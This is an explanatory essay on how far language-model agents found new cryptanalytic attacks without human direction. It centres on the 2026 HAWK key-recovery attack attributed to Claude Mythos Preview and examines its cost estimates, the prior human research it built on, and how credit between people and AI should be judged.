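# Can a language model solve a new cryptanalysis problem without human direction, and how should its share of a result be judged?

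## What cryptanalysis is and what working without human direction means

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and show who sent them. The earliest known account of it, by the Arab scholar al-Kindi, dates from the ninth century. Until recently the ideas came from human specialists, even when computers did the calculating. In 2026 language models began to find weaknesses that nobody had published. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two new attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and wrote that its model had produced them "mostly autonomously". How strong a claim that is depends on what a cryptanalytic result involves and which parts of the work people did.

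### Ciphers, signatures and attacks

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one, and anyone who holds the key can turn it back. The most widely used cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. A signer produces a digital signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits both the document and the signer. A web browser checks a signature to make sure that it has reached the right site, then uses a cipher to encrypt the data it exchanges with the site.

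An attack is a procedure that defeats this protection without being given the key. It might let someone read a message or forge a signature. A key-recovery attack goes further and obtains the secret key, or one that works equally well.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cryptanalysis to include errors in an algorithm's implementation (the code that programmers write from it) as well as weaknesses in the algorithm itself. A coding error usually affects one product and is fixed with a patch, whereas a flaw in the algorithm affects every system that uses it. Replacing an algorithm built into hardware and protocols takes years, as Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench*. Their benchmark of 191 tasks measures how well language models find attacks.

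### Why an attack that nobody can run may matter

An attacker can in principle try every key of any ordinary cipher. This is called brute force, and designers choose keys long enough to make it impractical. Cryptanalysts therefore judge an attack by comparing the number of steps it takes with the number brute force would take. They write these numbers as powers of two, because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. Lowering the exponent by one halves the work. If the best attack on some scheme falls from 2⁴⁰ steps to 2³⁰, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times faster. A machine that does a billion steps a second would finish it in about one second instead of 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10²² years for the 2¹²⁸ steps of a brute-force attack on a 128-bit key.

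Academic cryptographers call any attack that needs less work than brute force a "break", as Schneier explains in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*. An attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ encryptions therefore breaks a cipher with a 128-bit key. It is 262,144 times faster than brute force, but would still take the machine above about 40 million billion years. The attack may also need an impractical amount of memory, or more encrypted messages than anyone will ever send. It is still valuable as evidence that the cipher is weaker than its designers promised.

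Such evidence can turn out to be an early warning, as it did for SHA-1, a hash function that condenses a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Signature schemes commonly sign the fingerprint instead of the message, so if two messages share a fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. In February 2005 three Chinese cryptographers reduced this to 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer. Schneier (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, estimated that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could do that much work in 56 hours. He quoted a saying from the US National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," and urged everyone to move to another hash function, though he told ordinary internet users not to panic.

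The first actual collision came twelve years later. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) put the work at nine quintillion (2⁶³) SHA-1 computations, and the computing time at 6,500 years on ordinary processors plus 110 years on graphics processors. In December 2022 NIST announced that it would phase SHA-1 out by the end of 2030. Anyone who waited for the collision before moving off SHA-1 started twelve years late, and the migration is still not finished.

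### Weakened targets and public competitions

Cryptanalysts often start with a weakened version of the full scheme. Many ciphers repeat one basic step, called a round, and a reduced-round cipher repeats it fewer times. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Fluri and colleagues put the best known attacks at roughly 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. A laptop can run the five-round attack, but nobody can run the seven-round one, so the seven-round attack that Anthropic reported threatens no real data.

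Schneier writes that most breaks begin on reduced-round versions and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later, but this doesn't mean that most reduced-round attacks eventually reach the full cipher. AES, for example, has been a US standard since 2001, and no one has found a practical attack on all ten rounds. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a technique may work only because the cipher was weakened.

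Other schemes come in several sizes, and designers can offer a small one for practice. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) specifies the HAWK signature scheme with two parameter sets for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and a challenge parameter set, HAWK-256, intended only as a target for cryptanalysts. An attack may run to completion on HAWK-256 but be far from feasible on the larger sets, so a dramatic figure for the challenge set needs checking before anyone applies it to the others.

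Public standards competitions organise much of this work. They follow the pattern of NIST's AES competition of 1997 to 2000, in which teams published designs and others tried to break them over several rounds. HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition for digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025), NIST encouraged people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs. Nine candidates advanced in May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation, and NIST expected the next round to last about two years, according to its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK's team has since withdrawn it, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition,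 also failed late. It had reached the fourth round when researchers broke it with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

A competition also gives any later attacker, human or machine, a list of targets, a full specification for each and a claimed level of security to beat. These provide most of the framing, which consists of choosing the target, the question and what counts as success.

### Agents and harnesses

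A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in many steps and can run tools. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the output and continue from there. The harness, which some sources call the "scaffold", is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. For the HAWK work, Anthropic used a harness in which several agents exchanged messages inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents had access to the programming language Python, the mathematics software Sage and published cryptographic papers.

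CryptanalysisBench runs a simple version of the cycle. The agent reads a scheme's source code and documentation, chooses a weakness and a security property to attack, and submits a script. A separate program, which holds all the secrets, then runs the script against fresh keys, and the attack counts only if it succeeds.

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026) distinguishes this use of language models from an older line of research that trains neural networks directly on samples of plaintext, ciphertext or keys. Language-model agents analyse the algorithm, much as a human cryptanalyst would, and can draw on whatever their training data or harness contains.

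A harness can contain human input even if nobody types anything after the start. Someone normally chose the tools and the papers, and the written instructions could include anything from advice on keeping notes to the outline of an attack.

### The stages of a result

A published attack takes many stages of work, and different contributors can do different ones. The table divides the work into nine stages, and its last column lists things a person could do at each stage without supplying a mathematical or cryptographic idea.

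| Stage | What it consists of | Possible human input without a technical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Picking the scheme, or the weakened version, to attack | Naming it |
| Posing the question | Deciding what to look for and what would count as success | Asking for something better than the best published attack |
| Knowing the literature | Finding out what others have proved and tried | Providing a large collection of papers |
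| Having the key idea | Seeing the property that makes the attack work | None |
| Persisting | Going on after failures, without settling for an easier goal | Telling the model to continue |
| Implementing | Turning the idea into working code or a complete calculation | Paying for computing time |
| Verifying | Establishing that the attack works at the stated cost | Asking for another test |
| Crediting earlier work | Identifying which parts others had already published | Asking for sources |
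| Writing up | Producing an account that specialists can check | Correcting the prose |

An attempt can fail at any stage, although the key idea attracts most of the attention. The benchmark includes 49 schemes for which practical attacks were already known. Fluri and colleagues found that on most of the schemes a model failed to break, the model had located the right weakness but used up its budget before it had a working attack. Verification can also take longer than discovery. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in an AES attack that the model had found in a week. An attack that runs on an ordinary computer is much easier to check, because researchers can test whether it recovers a randomly chosen key.

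### Three readings of "without human direction"

Anthropic describes the two results together as mostly autonomous, the HAWK work as semi-autonomous, and the AES work as "almost entirely" autonomous in one place and "fully" autonomous in another. Readers could interpret these terms in at least three ways.

The most modest reading is that nobody gave the model technical guidance, meaning input that supplies or corrects a mathematical or cryptographic idea. People may still have steered it in nontechnical ways, such as by changing the target, asking for more effort or raising the standard. To support this reading, a developer would have to publish every human message in full, along with the opening prompt and the harness's instructions, and a specialist in that branch of cryptography would have to read them. A summary is not enough because it could leave out a short message that counts as technical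 guidance, such as "That step is wrong", which corrects an idea. Giving the model a library is not technical guidance, but giving it the single paper that contains the missing idea comes close. According to Anthropic, the person who ran the HAWK work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant kind of cryptography, which makes a decisive hint less likely but does not rule one out.

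"Without human direction" could also mean no steering of any kind after the start. This standard is weaker in one respect, because it allows an operator to give technical guidance by writing the crucial idea into the opening prompt. Showing that a result meets it requires a time-stamped log with no human message between the first prompt and the final output, plus a count of all the runs. The count matters because a researcher who reads a failed run, rewords the prompt and starts again is steering the series, even if nobody intervenes during a run. CryptanalysisBench comes close to this standard. Its agent has a fixed time limit, and Fluri and colleagues count a scheme as broken if at least one of two independent runs succeeds. Saarinen, by contrast, used perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours to implement and test one published attack, and he says that nothing very advanced works reliably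 in a single go.

In the strictest sense, working without human direction means that the model chose the target, the question and the test of success without any human framing. Evidence for this would have to cover what happened before the first prompt and show how the model came to work on the scheme. The AES work does not qualify, because a researcher named the cipher. The benchmark tasks do not qualify either, because their builders set the targets and the winning conditions. A model that picked a target from NIST's list of candidates would come closer, though people would still have drawn up the list.

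The strictness of a reading is a poor guide to how much credit depends on it. Any interested student could name one of nine public candidates, whereas a one-line hint about where the weakness lies might save months. A result can therefore fail the last reading even though the model contributed nearly all of its substance. Encouragement is harder to assess. "Keep going" contains no mathematics, but if the model would otherwise have stopped, there would have been no result. Dividing credit in such cases requires a separate method.

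### Three senses of "novel"

Calling a model's finding "novel" can also mean different things. An attack may be new to the model, meaning that the model derived it rather than recalling it from training data. If the attack was already in print, this is rediscovery, which is evidence of ability but adds nothing to what cryptographers know. It is also hard to prove that the model derived the attack, because a record of its work does not always show whether an idea came from memory. Fluri and colleagues therefore included the scheme AIMer as a control, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the reported end of the training data of the models they tested.

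An attack may be new to the literature, meaning that nobody has published it before. The evidence for this is a literature search, so a careful claim includes "to the best of our knowledge". Even a perfect search covers only what people chose to write down. In his course, Schneier cites one attack on MacGuffin, a cipher he designed with Matt Blaze, and says that many more exist, "none of which have been published". If a model found and published one of those today, the attack would be new to the literature but already known to some people.

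Newness in method is a stricter standard, because it requires a technique that specialists did not have. In one of the benchmark's best results, Claude Mythos 5 found a flaw in KINDI, an encryption scheme from an earlier NIST competition, and with it an error in the designers' published security proof. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of the flaw, but they describe it as an instance of a familiar pitfall. The HAWK attack raises the question of method more sharply. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already shown that knowing a certain hidden symmetry would halve the scheme's security in bits, and Saarinen judges that HAWK's designers were familiar with most of the ingredients of the attack that followed.

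## How Anthropic says the HAWK attack was found

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published the HAWK attack as a post for general readers, a technical paper and a working program. The paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Anthropic employees Straznickas and Weis, sets out the mathematics and includes three sentences on what people and AI each did. The post is the main first-hand source on how the attack was found.

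### Sixty hours and two workers

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. One researcher operated it over one week through a multi-agent harness similar to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic calls the agents "workers".

HAWK starts from a highly regular lattice, a grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and disguises it. Anyone who can undo the disguise can sign messages in the owner's name. Van Gent and Pulles had shown how much a hidden symmetry of the lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one. Anthropic says the agents reviewed the literature extensively, then reasoned mathematically and ran computer experiments, and found a symmetry that an attacker can work out from the public key. To convince themselves and the operator, they then wrote a program that carried out the whole attack and checked the outcome.

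Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in API charges for using the model. That sum doesn't include the time of the operator or of everyone who checked the result afterwards.

The agents nearly lost the key idea. Two workers started to investigate it, and one rejected it as infeasible. The other carried on and found a way to exploit it fully. They kept exchanging messages until both agreed they had an effective attack. A lone agent that made the same mistake might have dropped the idea for good, so whoever decided to use several workers that could write to each other contributed to the result, though not mathematically.

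Anthropic does not say how many workers there were, how long the idea stayed rejected, or whether the operator was reading the messages at the time. These details matter because a person who typed "look at that again" would have saved the attack without supplying any mathematics.

### What the operator did and what Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic writes that the agents worked independently "for the most part" and that human input "was limited to project management". As examples, it says the operator advised the model on how to keep track of its ideas and which software libraries to use when checking results by computer. Both count as nontechnical steering. The advice about libraries is closer to technical guidance, since a good library can make a test fast enough to run, but it doesn't indicate where HAWK is weak.

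The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices. They could probably follow much of the argument and notice a gap in a proof, but would be less likely to know which symmetry to look for.

Anthropic does not say who chose HAWK, or why. HAWK was an easy choice because NIST had put it on a short public list and said where to look. Moody, Alagic and colleagues (2026) announced the nine candidates for the third round in *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature*. Straznickas and Weis quote a passage of that report in which NIST encourages further analysis of HAWK's security assumptions, particularly "within the specific structure of cyclotomic number fields". HAWK builds its lattices from these number systems, and the symmetry that the model found comes from their structure. NIST issued the report in May 2026 and Anthropic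 sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so the agents may have had the report among their papers. The post does not list those papers or give dates for the 60 hours, so it is unclear whether they did.

Anthropic also does not say how many other schemes it had tried by the time it got the HAWK and AES results, or how many runs on HAWK had failed. It writes that it "broadened" its search after those results, which suggests that they were early successes. The failures matter for the cost figure, because if Anthropic had also spent $100,000 on each of 19 other schemes without success, an attack would have cost it $2 million.

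The last gap is that Anthropic released a paper and code for HAWK, but no prompts or log. For the AES attack, it quoted the researcher's prompts, typos included, and released a document of the model's reasoning when it reached the main insight. For HAWK, readers have only Anthropic's description of the operator's messages, so they cannot check whether any of them contained a technical idea.

### A faster attack that is still exponential

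The attack produces a key that works as well as the original. The computation it requires still grows exponentially with the size of the scheme, so it is far from practical against HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the two parameter sets meant for use. Straznickas and Weis ran the full attack only on HAWK-256, the challenge parameter set, and did not attempt HAWK-512. Their program has an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack does not work against the other candidates in the competition or lattice cryptography in general.

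In the post, Anthropic estimates the work needed to attack HAWK-256 at 2⁶⁴ before the discovery and 2³⁸ after it. Straznickas and Weis agree on the second number but have 2⁶² for the first. The difference has to do with what these numbers measure. Most of the work in any such attack goes into solving the shortest vector problem (SVP), which means finding the shortest step between two points of a lattice. The paper's table gives the work needed to solve it once, under two cost models.

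In the simpler model, Core-SVP, the work an attack requires is 2 to the power 0.292β, where β is the dimension in which the attacker has to solve the problem. HAWK's designers put β at 211 for HAWK-256, which makes the exponent 61.6, or 62 when rounded. The new attack lowers β to 129 and the exponent to 37.7, or 38 when rounded. The other model counts logic gates, the elementary operations of a circuit, and its estimate falls from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵².

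Neither model gives 2⁶⁴. That number probably comes from the HAWK specification, in which Bos and colleagues estimate the security of HAWK-256 at "around 64 bits". If so, Anthropic compared a rounded estimate with a calculated figure. Its numbers imply that the computation needed for an attack fell by a factor of 67 million. Using Core-SVP for both figures gives a factor of 17 million, and using the gate count gives about four million. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether the attack works, but anyone who quotes the improvement should say which model it comes from.

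The 2³⁸ figure is a Core-SVP estimate, which leaves out much of the work on both sides of the comparison and is more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how long one will take. A machine that does a billion steps a second would finish 2³⁸ steps in under five minutes, but the real attack takes hours on 96 cores.

For the larger parameter sets, Straznickas and Weis also estimate the number of gates needed for the whole attack. They multiply the gates needed for one solution by the number of times the attacker has to solve the problem. The table shows each estimate before and after the discovery.

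| Parameter set | Core-SVP, one solution | Gates, one solution | Gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶² → 2³⁸ | 2⁷⁴ → 2⁵² | no estimate |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹³² → 2⁷⁵ | 2¹⁴¹ → 2⁸⁶ | 2¹⁵⁰ → 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁷⁴ → 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁷⁸ → 2¹⁵⁸ | 2²⁸⁸ → 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. The totals in the last column show a smaller reduction, with the exponent falling by 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. But these totals are conservative because they are calculated with the largest number of repetitions the proof allows. Using the HAWK designers' less rigorous method, Straznickas and Weis get exponents of about 81 and 147, close to half of 150 and 288. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair description of what the attack probably achieves, though it is somewhat more than Straznickas and Weis have proved.

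### "Mostly autonomously", "AI-assisted" and the headlines

Anthropic describes the model's work on the two attacks together as "mostly autonomously" done, but it claims less autonomy for HAWK alone. It writes that the model worked "semi-autonomously" on HAWK, with "occasional human guidance and nontechnical direction", and that a researcher "worked together with Claude".

Straznickas and Weis are more reserved still. They write that the majority of the mathematical discoveries "were AI-assisted", and that the human authors' contribution "mainly consisted of directing, organizing and verifying AI work". If people mostly directed, organised and verified, the model must have done most of the mathematics. "AI-assisted" alone would not show this, since it could also describe a mathematician who used a model to check some algebra. The words "majority" and "mainly" suggest that people did some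 of the mathematics themselves, but Straznickas and Weis do not say which discoveries those were.

Anthropic also announced the result on pqc-forum, the public mailing list for NIST's post-quantum competitions. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells post-quantum security assessments, quotes the announcement as crediting the result to the model, "with minimal technical guidance from people". This wording implies some technical guidance, whereas the post describes the human input as project management and the direction as nontechnical.

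These statements are consistent if the technical guidance mentioned on the forum means advice like that about software libraries, and if "directing" in the paper means managing the project. They can't all be true if the operator corrected a mathematical step, since that would go beyond project management. On the most modest reading, "without human direction" requires only that nobody supplied or corrected a technical idea. The post supports the claim in that sense, and the forum announcement nearly does.

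Outside commentators claimed more than the evidence for HAWK supports. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), concluded that models can now extend known attacks "without detailed human intervention". He cited the prompts in Anthropic's post, which all come from the AES work. He may well be right about HAWK too, but those prompts aren't evidence of how the HAWK attack was found.

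Press coverage simplified the story further. The headline of Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) credits only the model, while the opening sentence describes the model as helping to find the flaw. Both fit Anthropic's account if the headline is read as shorthand. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* does not, because four hours is the running time of the finished attack, which took 60 hours to find and develop. The summary under that headline also omits "mostly" before "autonomously" and places the symmetry in a "seven-round HAWK-256 test", although HAWK-256 has no seven-round version and the seven rounds belong to AES.

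One of the strongest claims came from Cong Ling, a researcher with no stake in Anthropic's success, whose group had proposed its own attacks on HAWK. On 30 July he told the forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", in a message that Saarinen reproduces. Ling meant that AI had outpaced his group. That is compatible with every account of the discovery, because it doesn't depend on how much help the model had.

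### How others checked the attack

Straznickas and Weis recovered signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys that they had made with the designers' key generator. For one public key, two independent runs produced different but equivalent signing keys. They signed a message with each recovered key, and the designers' reference software accepted the signature. Green notes that one can simply send people the code. The released program can also generate a fresh key and attack it, so a sceptic does not have to rely on examples that Anthropic picked.

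The claim about HAWK's larger parameter sets rests on a mathematical proof that someone has to read, because a successful run on HAWK-256 does not prove anything about them. HAWK's designers were best placed to check the proof, and Anthropic sent them the attack in June, weeks before publication. They also had good reason to look for a mistake, which makes their verdict stronger evidence than a friendly reviewer's would be. In their acknowledgements, Straznickas and Weis name Thomas Pornin and his colleagues on the HAWK team as reviewers, and particularly thank them for advice on crediting parts of the attack to the right people, "something AI-assisted work makes more difficult". The draft that the designers saw evidently did not give earlier researchers all the credit they were due.

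The Hacker News found no replies on the forum when it first looked, and no independent reproduction of the HAWK-256 recovery. According to Qtonic Quantum, a cryptographer replied within about five hours of the announcement that the result checked out independently. Qtonic Quantum's summary does not make clear whether the cryptographer had read the proof, run Anthropic's program or written a new program, and these checks differ in strength.

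The HAWK team withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, about 17 hours after the announcement. The team had known of the attack since June, so, as Qtonic Quantum points out, the 17 hours should not be taken as the time the evaluation took. In their notice, according to The Hacker News, they confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs, β in the cost models. They added that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

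In the specification, HAWK's sizes go up in powers of two, so the next step after HAWK-512 is HAWK-1024. This raises the combined size of a public key and a signature from 1,579 bytes to 3,661. According to Qtonic Quantum, one participant in the forum thread had already remarked that the larger figure is about the same as for ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme that NIST has standardised. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and a repaired version would have offered little of it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken and that people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

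The paper appeared on 3 August on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new work. In the abstract posted there, Straznickas and Weis call HAWK a current third-round candidate, although it had been withdrawn five days earlier.

### What a developer's own account can establish

The attack is real. Its program runs, and HAWK's designers, who had the most to lose, accepted it. But these checks concern the mathematics, and they would have had the same result if a human expert had written every line. The designers could read the proof and identify the parts others had published, but they couldn't observe the 60 hours in which the agents worked. Anthropic is the only source for what happened in that time, and it has a financial interest in the account because it sells access to its models.

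Some parts of Anthropic's account deserve more trust than the rest because they are unflattering. Anthropic volunteered that a worker had wrongly thrown out the key idea, and its researchers admitted that they had needed help with attribution. It also used "semi-autonomously" for HAWK but "fully autonomously" for AES. A company that wanted to exaggerate the model's independence would have little reason to draw that distinction. These details don't replace the missing log, but they make deliberate overstatement less likely than honest omission. The people who wrote the summary may not remember, or may not have noticed, which of their remarks made a difference.

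Even a complete log of one successful run would not show how much the operator mattered. Measuring that would require running the same model on HAWK several more times without any human messages and counting how often it found the attack. The operator's "project management" would have mattered little if most of those runs succeeded, and a great deal if none did. Anthropic could run this test because Mythos Preview's training ended before the attack existed, but it reports no such comparison.

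Anthropic also compares the model's 60 hours with the two years in which HAWK had survived expert review. But the 60 hours are working time for a team of agents with a single target, while the two years are the calendar time of a competition whose reviewers had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do. The agents could also read what those reviewers had written, including the paper by van Gent and Pulles. According to Leiden University, van Gent now believes that only one modest step was missing.

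## What human researchers already knew about HAWK

Van Gent gave that verdict after the attack was public, when anyone could read the missing step. The work he and others had published before the summer of 2026 is a better guide to how much the model had to add. That work already contained most of the attack and a proof of what the missing step would make possible.

### A symmetry worth half the security

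A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that puts the lattice exactly back on top of itself. For example, you can turn squared paper by 90 degrees about a grid point, or flip it over. HAWK starts from the equivalent of squared paper in hundreds of dimensions, where the symmetries consist of swapping and reversing axes. The disguise preserves these symmetries but hides most of them from anyone who has only the public key.

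Some symmetries stay visible because HAWK builds its lattice from a special number system, which keeps the keys short. HAWK-256 has 1,024 of these visible symmetries, which specialists call trivial. The designers knew of half of them from the start. Luo, Jiang and colleagues found the other half in 2024, which showed that specialists could overlook a symmetry. Their discovery gave no attack on HAWK, but it invalidated an assumption in the designers' argument that nobody could forge a signature, and the designers had to amend that argument for the second round of NIST's competition.

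Van Gent and Pulles worked out how much one more symmetry would help an attacker. They proved that any symmetry beyond the trivial ones determines a smaller lattice inside the full one, with at most half as many dimensions. An attacker who finds a shortest step in the smaller lattice can quickly use it to compute a working key. The work needed to find that step grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions halves the exponent, and HAWK would lose at least half its bits of security. This estimate of the work relies on rules of thumb that cryptographers normally use, but the rest is proved.

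Their formula also gives the dimension in which the attacker would have to solve the shortest vector problem. It is 129 for HAWK-256, 257 for HAWK-512 and 513 for HAWK-1024. The attack that Anthropic announced 14 months after van Gent and Pulles posted their paper has the same dimensions.

They did not know how to get such a symmetry from a public key, and they doubted it was feasible. They reasoned that if finding one were easy, breaking HAWK would be much easier than people thought, and they took this as evidence that finding one is hard. But they added that it "may just as well be" that HAWK's underlying problem was easier than people assumed. In the abstract, they wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security but opened a new avenue of attack.

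Pulles, who is also one of HAWK's designers, raised the question in a talk at a workshop in Bordeaux on 18 June 2025. On one slide, he asked whether there were more symmetries that are easy to compute. On his closing slide, he described two possible worlds, one in which someone finds an extra symmetry and HAWK is insecure, and one in which finding one is infeasible and HAWK is secure. Anyone who had read the paper or seen the talk knew to look for an extra symmetry and knew that finding one would make HAWK insecure, but didn't know whether the search could succeed.

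### Where the other parts came from

Straznickas and Weis say in their introduction which parts of the attack they took from others. Van Gent and Pulles showed how to get from a symmetry to a key. Another part is a method published in 2023 by Léo Ducas, who, like Pulles, helped to design HAWK. It undoes the disguise of a square lattice by solving the shortest vector problem in only about half the lattice's dimensions. Used directly on HAWK, the method gains nothing. The lattice of HAWK-256 has 512 dimensions, so the method needs to solve the problem in 257, and the designers already assumed an attack that needs only 211.

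Ducas's method becomes useful if the attacker can run it on a smaller lattice. In 2024, Bambury and Nguyen extended it to almost square lattices. In 2025, Chevignard and colleagues showed how to use only the public key to construct a lattice whose shortest vector is the secret, but for HAWK-256 that lattice still had 512 dimensions. The lattice in the 2026 attack has 256 dimensions, is almost square, and contains the extra symmetry as one of its shortest vectors.

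Straznickas and Weis present their way of reaching this smaller lattice as new. HAWK's number system has three basic symmetries that undo themselves when applied twice, the most familiar being complex conjugation. They used one of the other two, and they know of no earlier attack in this line of work that used either. Their construction gives 256 dimensions, while a related one using complex conjugation gives 384, and they attribute the improvement to this difference.

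Ducas's proof that his method keeps making progress fails for the new lattice, so they had to replace it with an argument adapted from Bambury and Nguyen. They also proved a step that van Gent and Pulles had only estimated. They ran their program's heaviest computation with software that Zhao, Ding and Yang had published in 2025.

The attack builds on a lot of prior work, but its new idea was not a routine step from that work. The core of the idea takes up about four pages, and nobody had written it down before. A specialist can follow those pages in far less time than it takes to come up with them.

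### Was the missing step really modest?

Those who have commented agree that most of what the attack needed was already available. Van Gent calls the missing step modest. Ducas told Leiden University that a final step is often easier because you know where you want to go, and that "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place." He thinks the attack built on ideas that van Gent and others were already exploring. Matthew Green thinks it came from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without fundamentally new mathematics.

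Green wrote the day after the announcement and expected that specialists might disagree with him. He had also asked Claude for its opinion, and quotes its answer that none of the ingredients were exotic, so his assessment is not entirely independent of the models he was assessing. But it matches what Saarinen and the two Dutch researchers think, who know the subject better.

Hindsight makes all these estimates too low. Once someone has pointed out that the number system has other symmetries, trying them seems natural, and it is hard to remember how the problem looked before. The people closest to the work also have a personal stake, since a smaller final step leaves more of the credit for the attack to van Gent and Pulles, and Ducas wrote one of the components. But neither van Gent nor Ducas is simply exaggerating his own contribution. Van Gent's remark is also an admission that he missed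 the last step after making progress towards an attack himself, and Ducas, as a designer of HAWK, would look better if the attack had required exceptional insight.

Van Gent and Pulles posted their paper on 22 May 2025, and Anthropic sent HAWK's designers the attack in June 2026. Nobody published the step in the intervening year, although some well-qualified people were working on related problems. Van Gent published further work in 2025 on the problem underlying HAWK, together with van Woerden, another of the scheme's designers. If the step had been obvious to a specialist who was looking for it, one of them would probably have found it.

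Over a year, researchers might have spent only a few weeks on this question, or a few afternoons. The paper that raised it also gave a reason to expect failure. NIST gave one too, in the section of its May 2026 report that called for more analysis, where it said that earlier techniques seemed not to apply to HAWK's number systems. Researchers who expect to find nothing have little reason to search for long, so part of the model's contribution may have been doing the search at all.

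The agent that rejected the key idea during Anthropic's run had access to the literature, and nobody knew the answer yet. Its decision is therefore hindsight-free evidence that the right choice was not obvious, even to an agent working on the problem.

Ducas's distinction between direction and final step is useful, but he draws the line in slightly the wrong place. People had already published the general direction, which was to look for an extra symmetry. Choosing which symmetry of the number system to try is also a question of direction, and the literature didn't help with that because the earlier attacks had all used complex conjugation. "Modest" fairly describes the length of the step but understates how hard it was to pick out from the alternatives.

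### Other attempts on HAWK

Ducas also says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers came very close. He does not name them, but he may be thinking of attacks like those in Pulles's talk, which included a slide with the words "dodged two bullets" about HAWK. One was an algorithm from 2002 that solves a simpler version of HAWK's problem. The other was a group of attacks from 2024 and 2025 that work in a different type of number system from HAWK's. Either would have broken HAWK if its designers had made a different choice.

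Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) made another attempt in June 2026, the month Anthropic contacted the designers. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described an algorithm that they believed would recover the key in polynomial time, meaning the work would grow far more slowly with the size of the scheme than in any exponential attack. That would have been much worse for HAWK than the attack Anthropic found. Their argument depended on four unproved assumptions about numbers, which they had not tested, so they did not claim to have broken the scheme.

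Five days later they conceded that one assumption was not enough. They had left a large class of objects out of a count, and when those were included, the algorithm appeared to need more than polynomial time. *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) followed on 5 July. This AI-assisted refutation includes a machine-checked argument that the running time is super-polynomial under stated assumptions.

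Cong Ling, one of Nelson's co-authors, told NIST's forum that AI had outpaced his group "in both cases", meaning this paper and an earlier one. The group presented the earlier work at Eurocrypt 2026, a method that in Ling's words "potentially implies" an attack on HAWK-256 in dimension 256. That dimension refers to a more specialised lattice problem, so it can't be compared directly with the 129 of Anthropic's attack. In the earlier case, the group had a partial result and a model got further. But in this paper the group had made a mistake, which a cryptographer using models helped to expose. Ling's message is also one competitor's impression, and he does not say how close his group was to the step that the model found.

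Two other attacks did work, though less well than Anthropic's. The first is by Hengyi Luo. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on PostQuantum.com, reports that Luo posted it in the forum thread about Anthropic's attack and credited it to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, working with minimal human guidance. The draft describing the attack is anonymous and dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic's announcement. Qtonic Quantum gives the same model and date, and adds that a coding agent implemented the attack.

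Both of these are second-hand accounts of one forum thread, and Luo's own post has not been found. The best scholarly evidence is an entry for Luo's paper in the bibliography of a paper on another attack, and that entry does not mention a model. The attack's existence is therefore well supported, but the claim about GPT-5.6's share of it rests on reports of what Luo wrote. Luo also has the same name as the first author of the 2024 paper that described the second half of HAWK's trivial symmetries. If they are the same person, the "minimal" guidance came from one of the few people who had already found an overlooked symmetry in HAWK, and who could frame the question very well before the model did anything.

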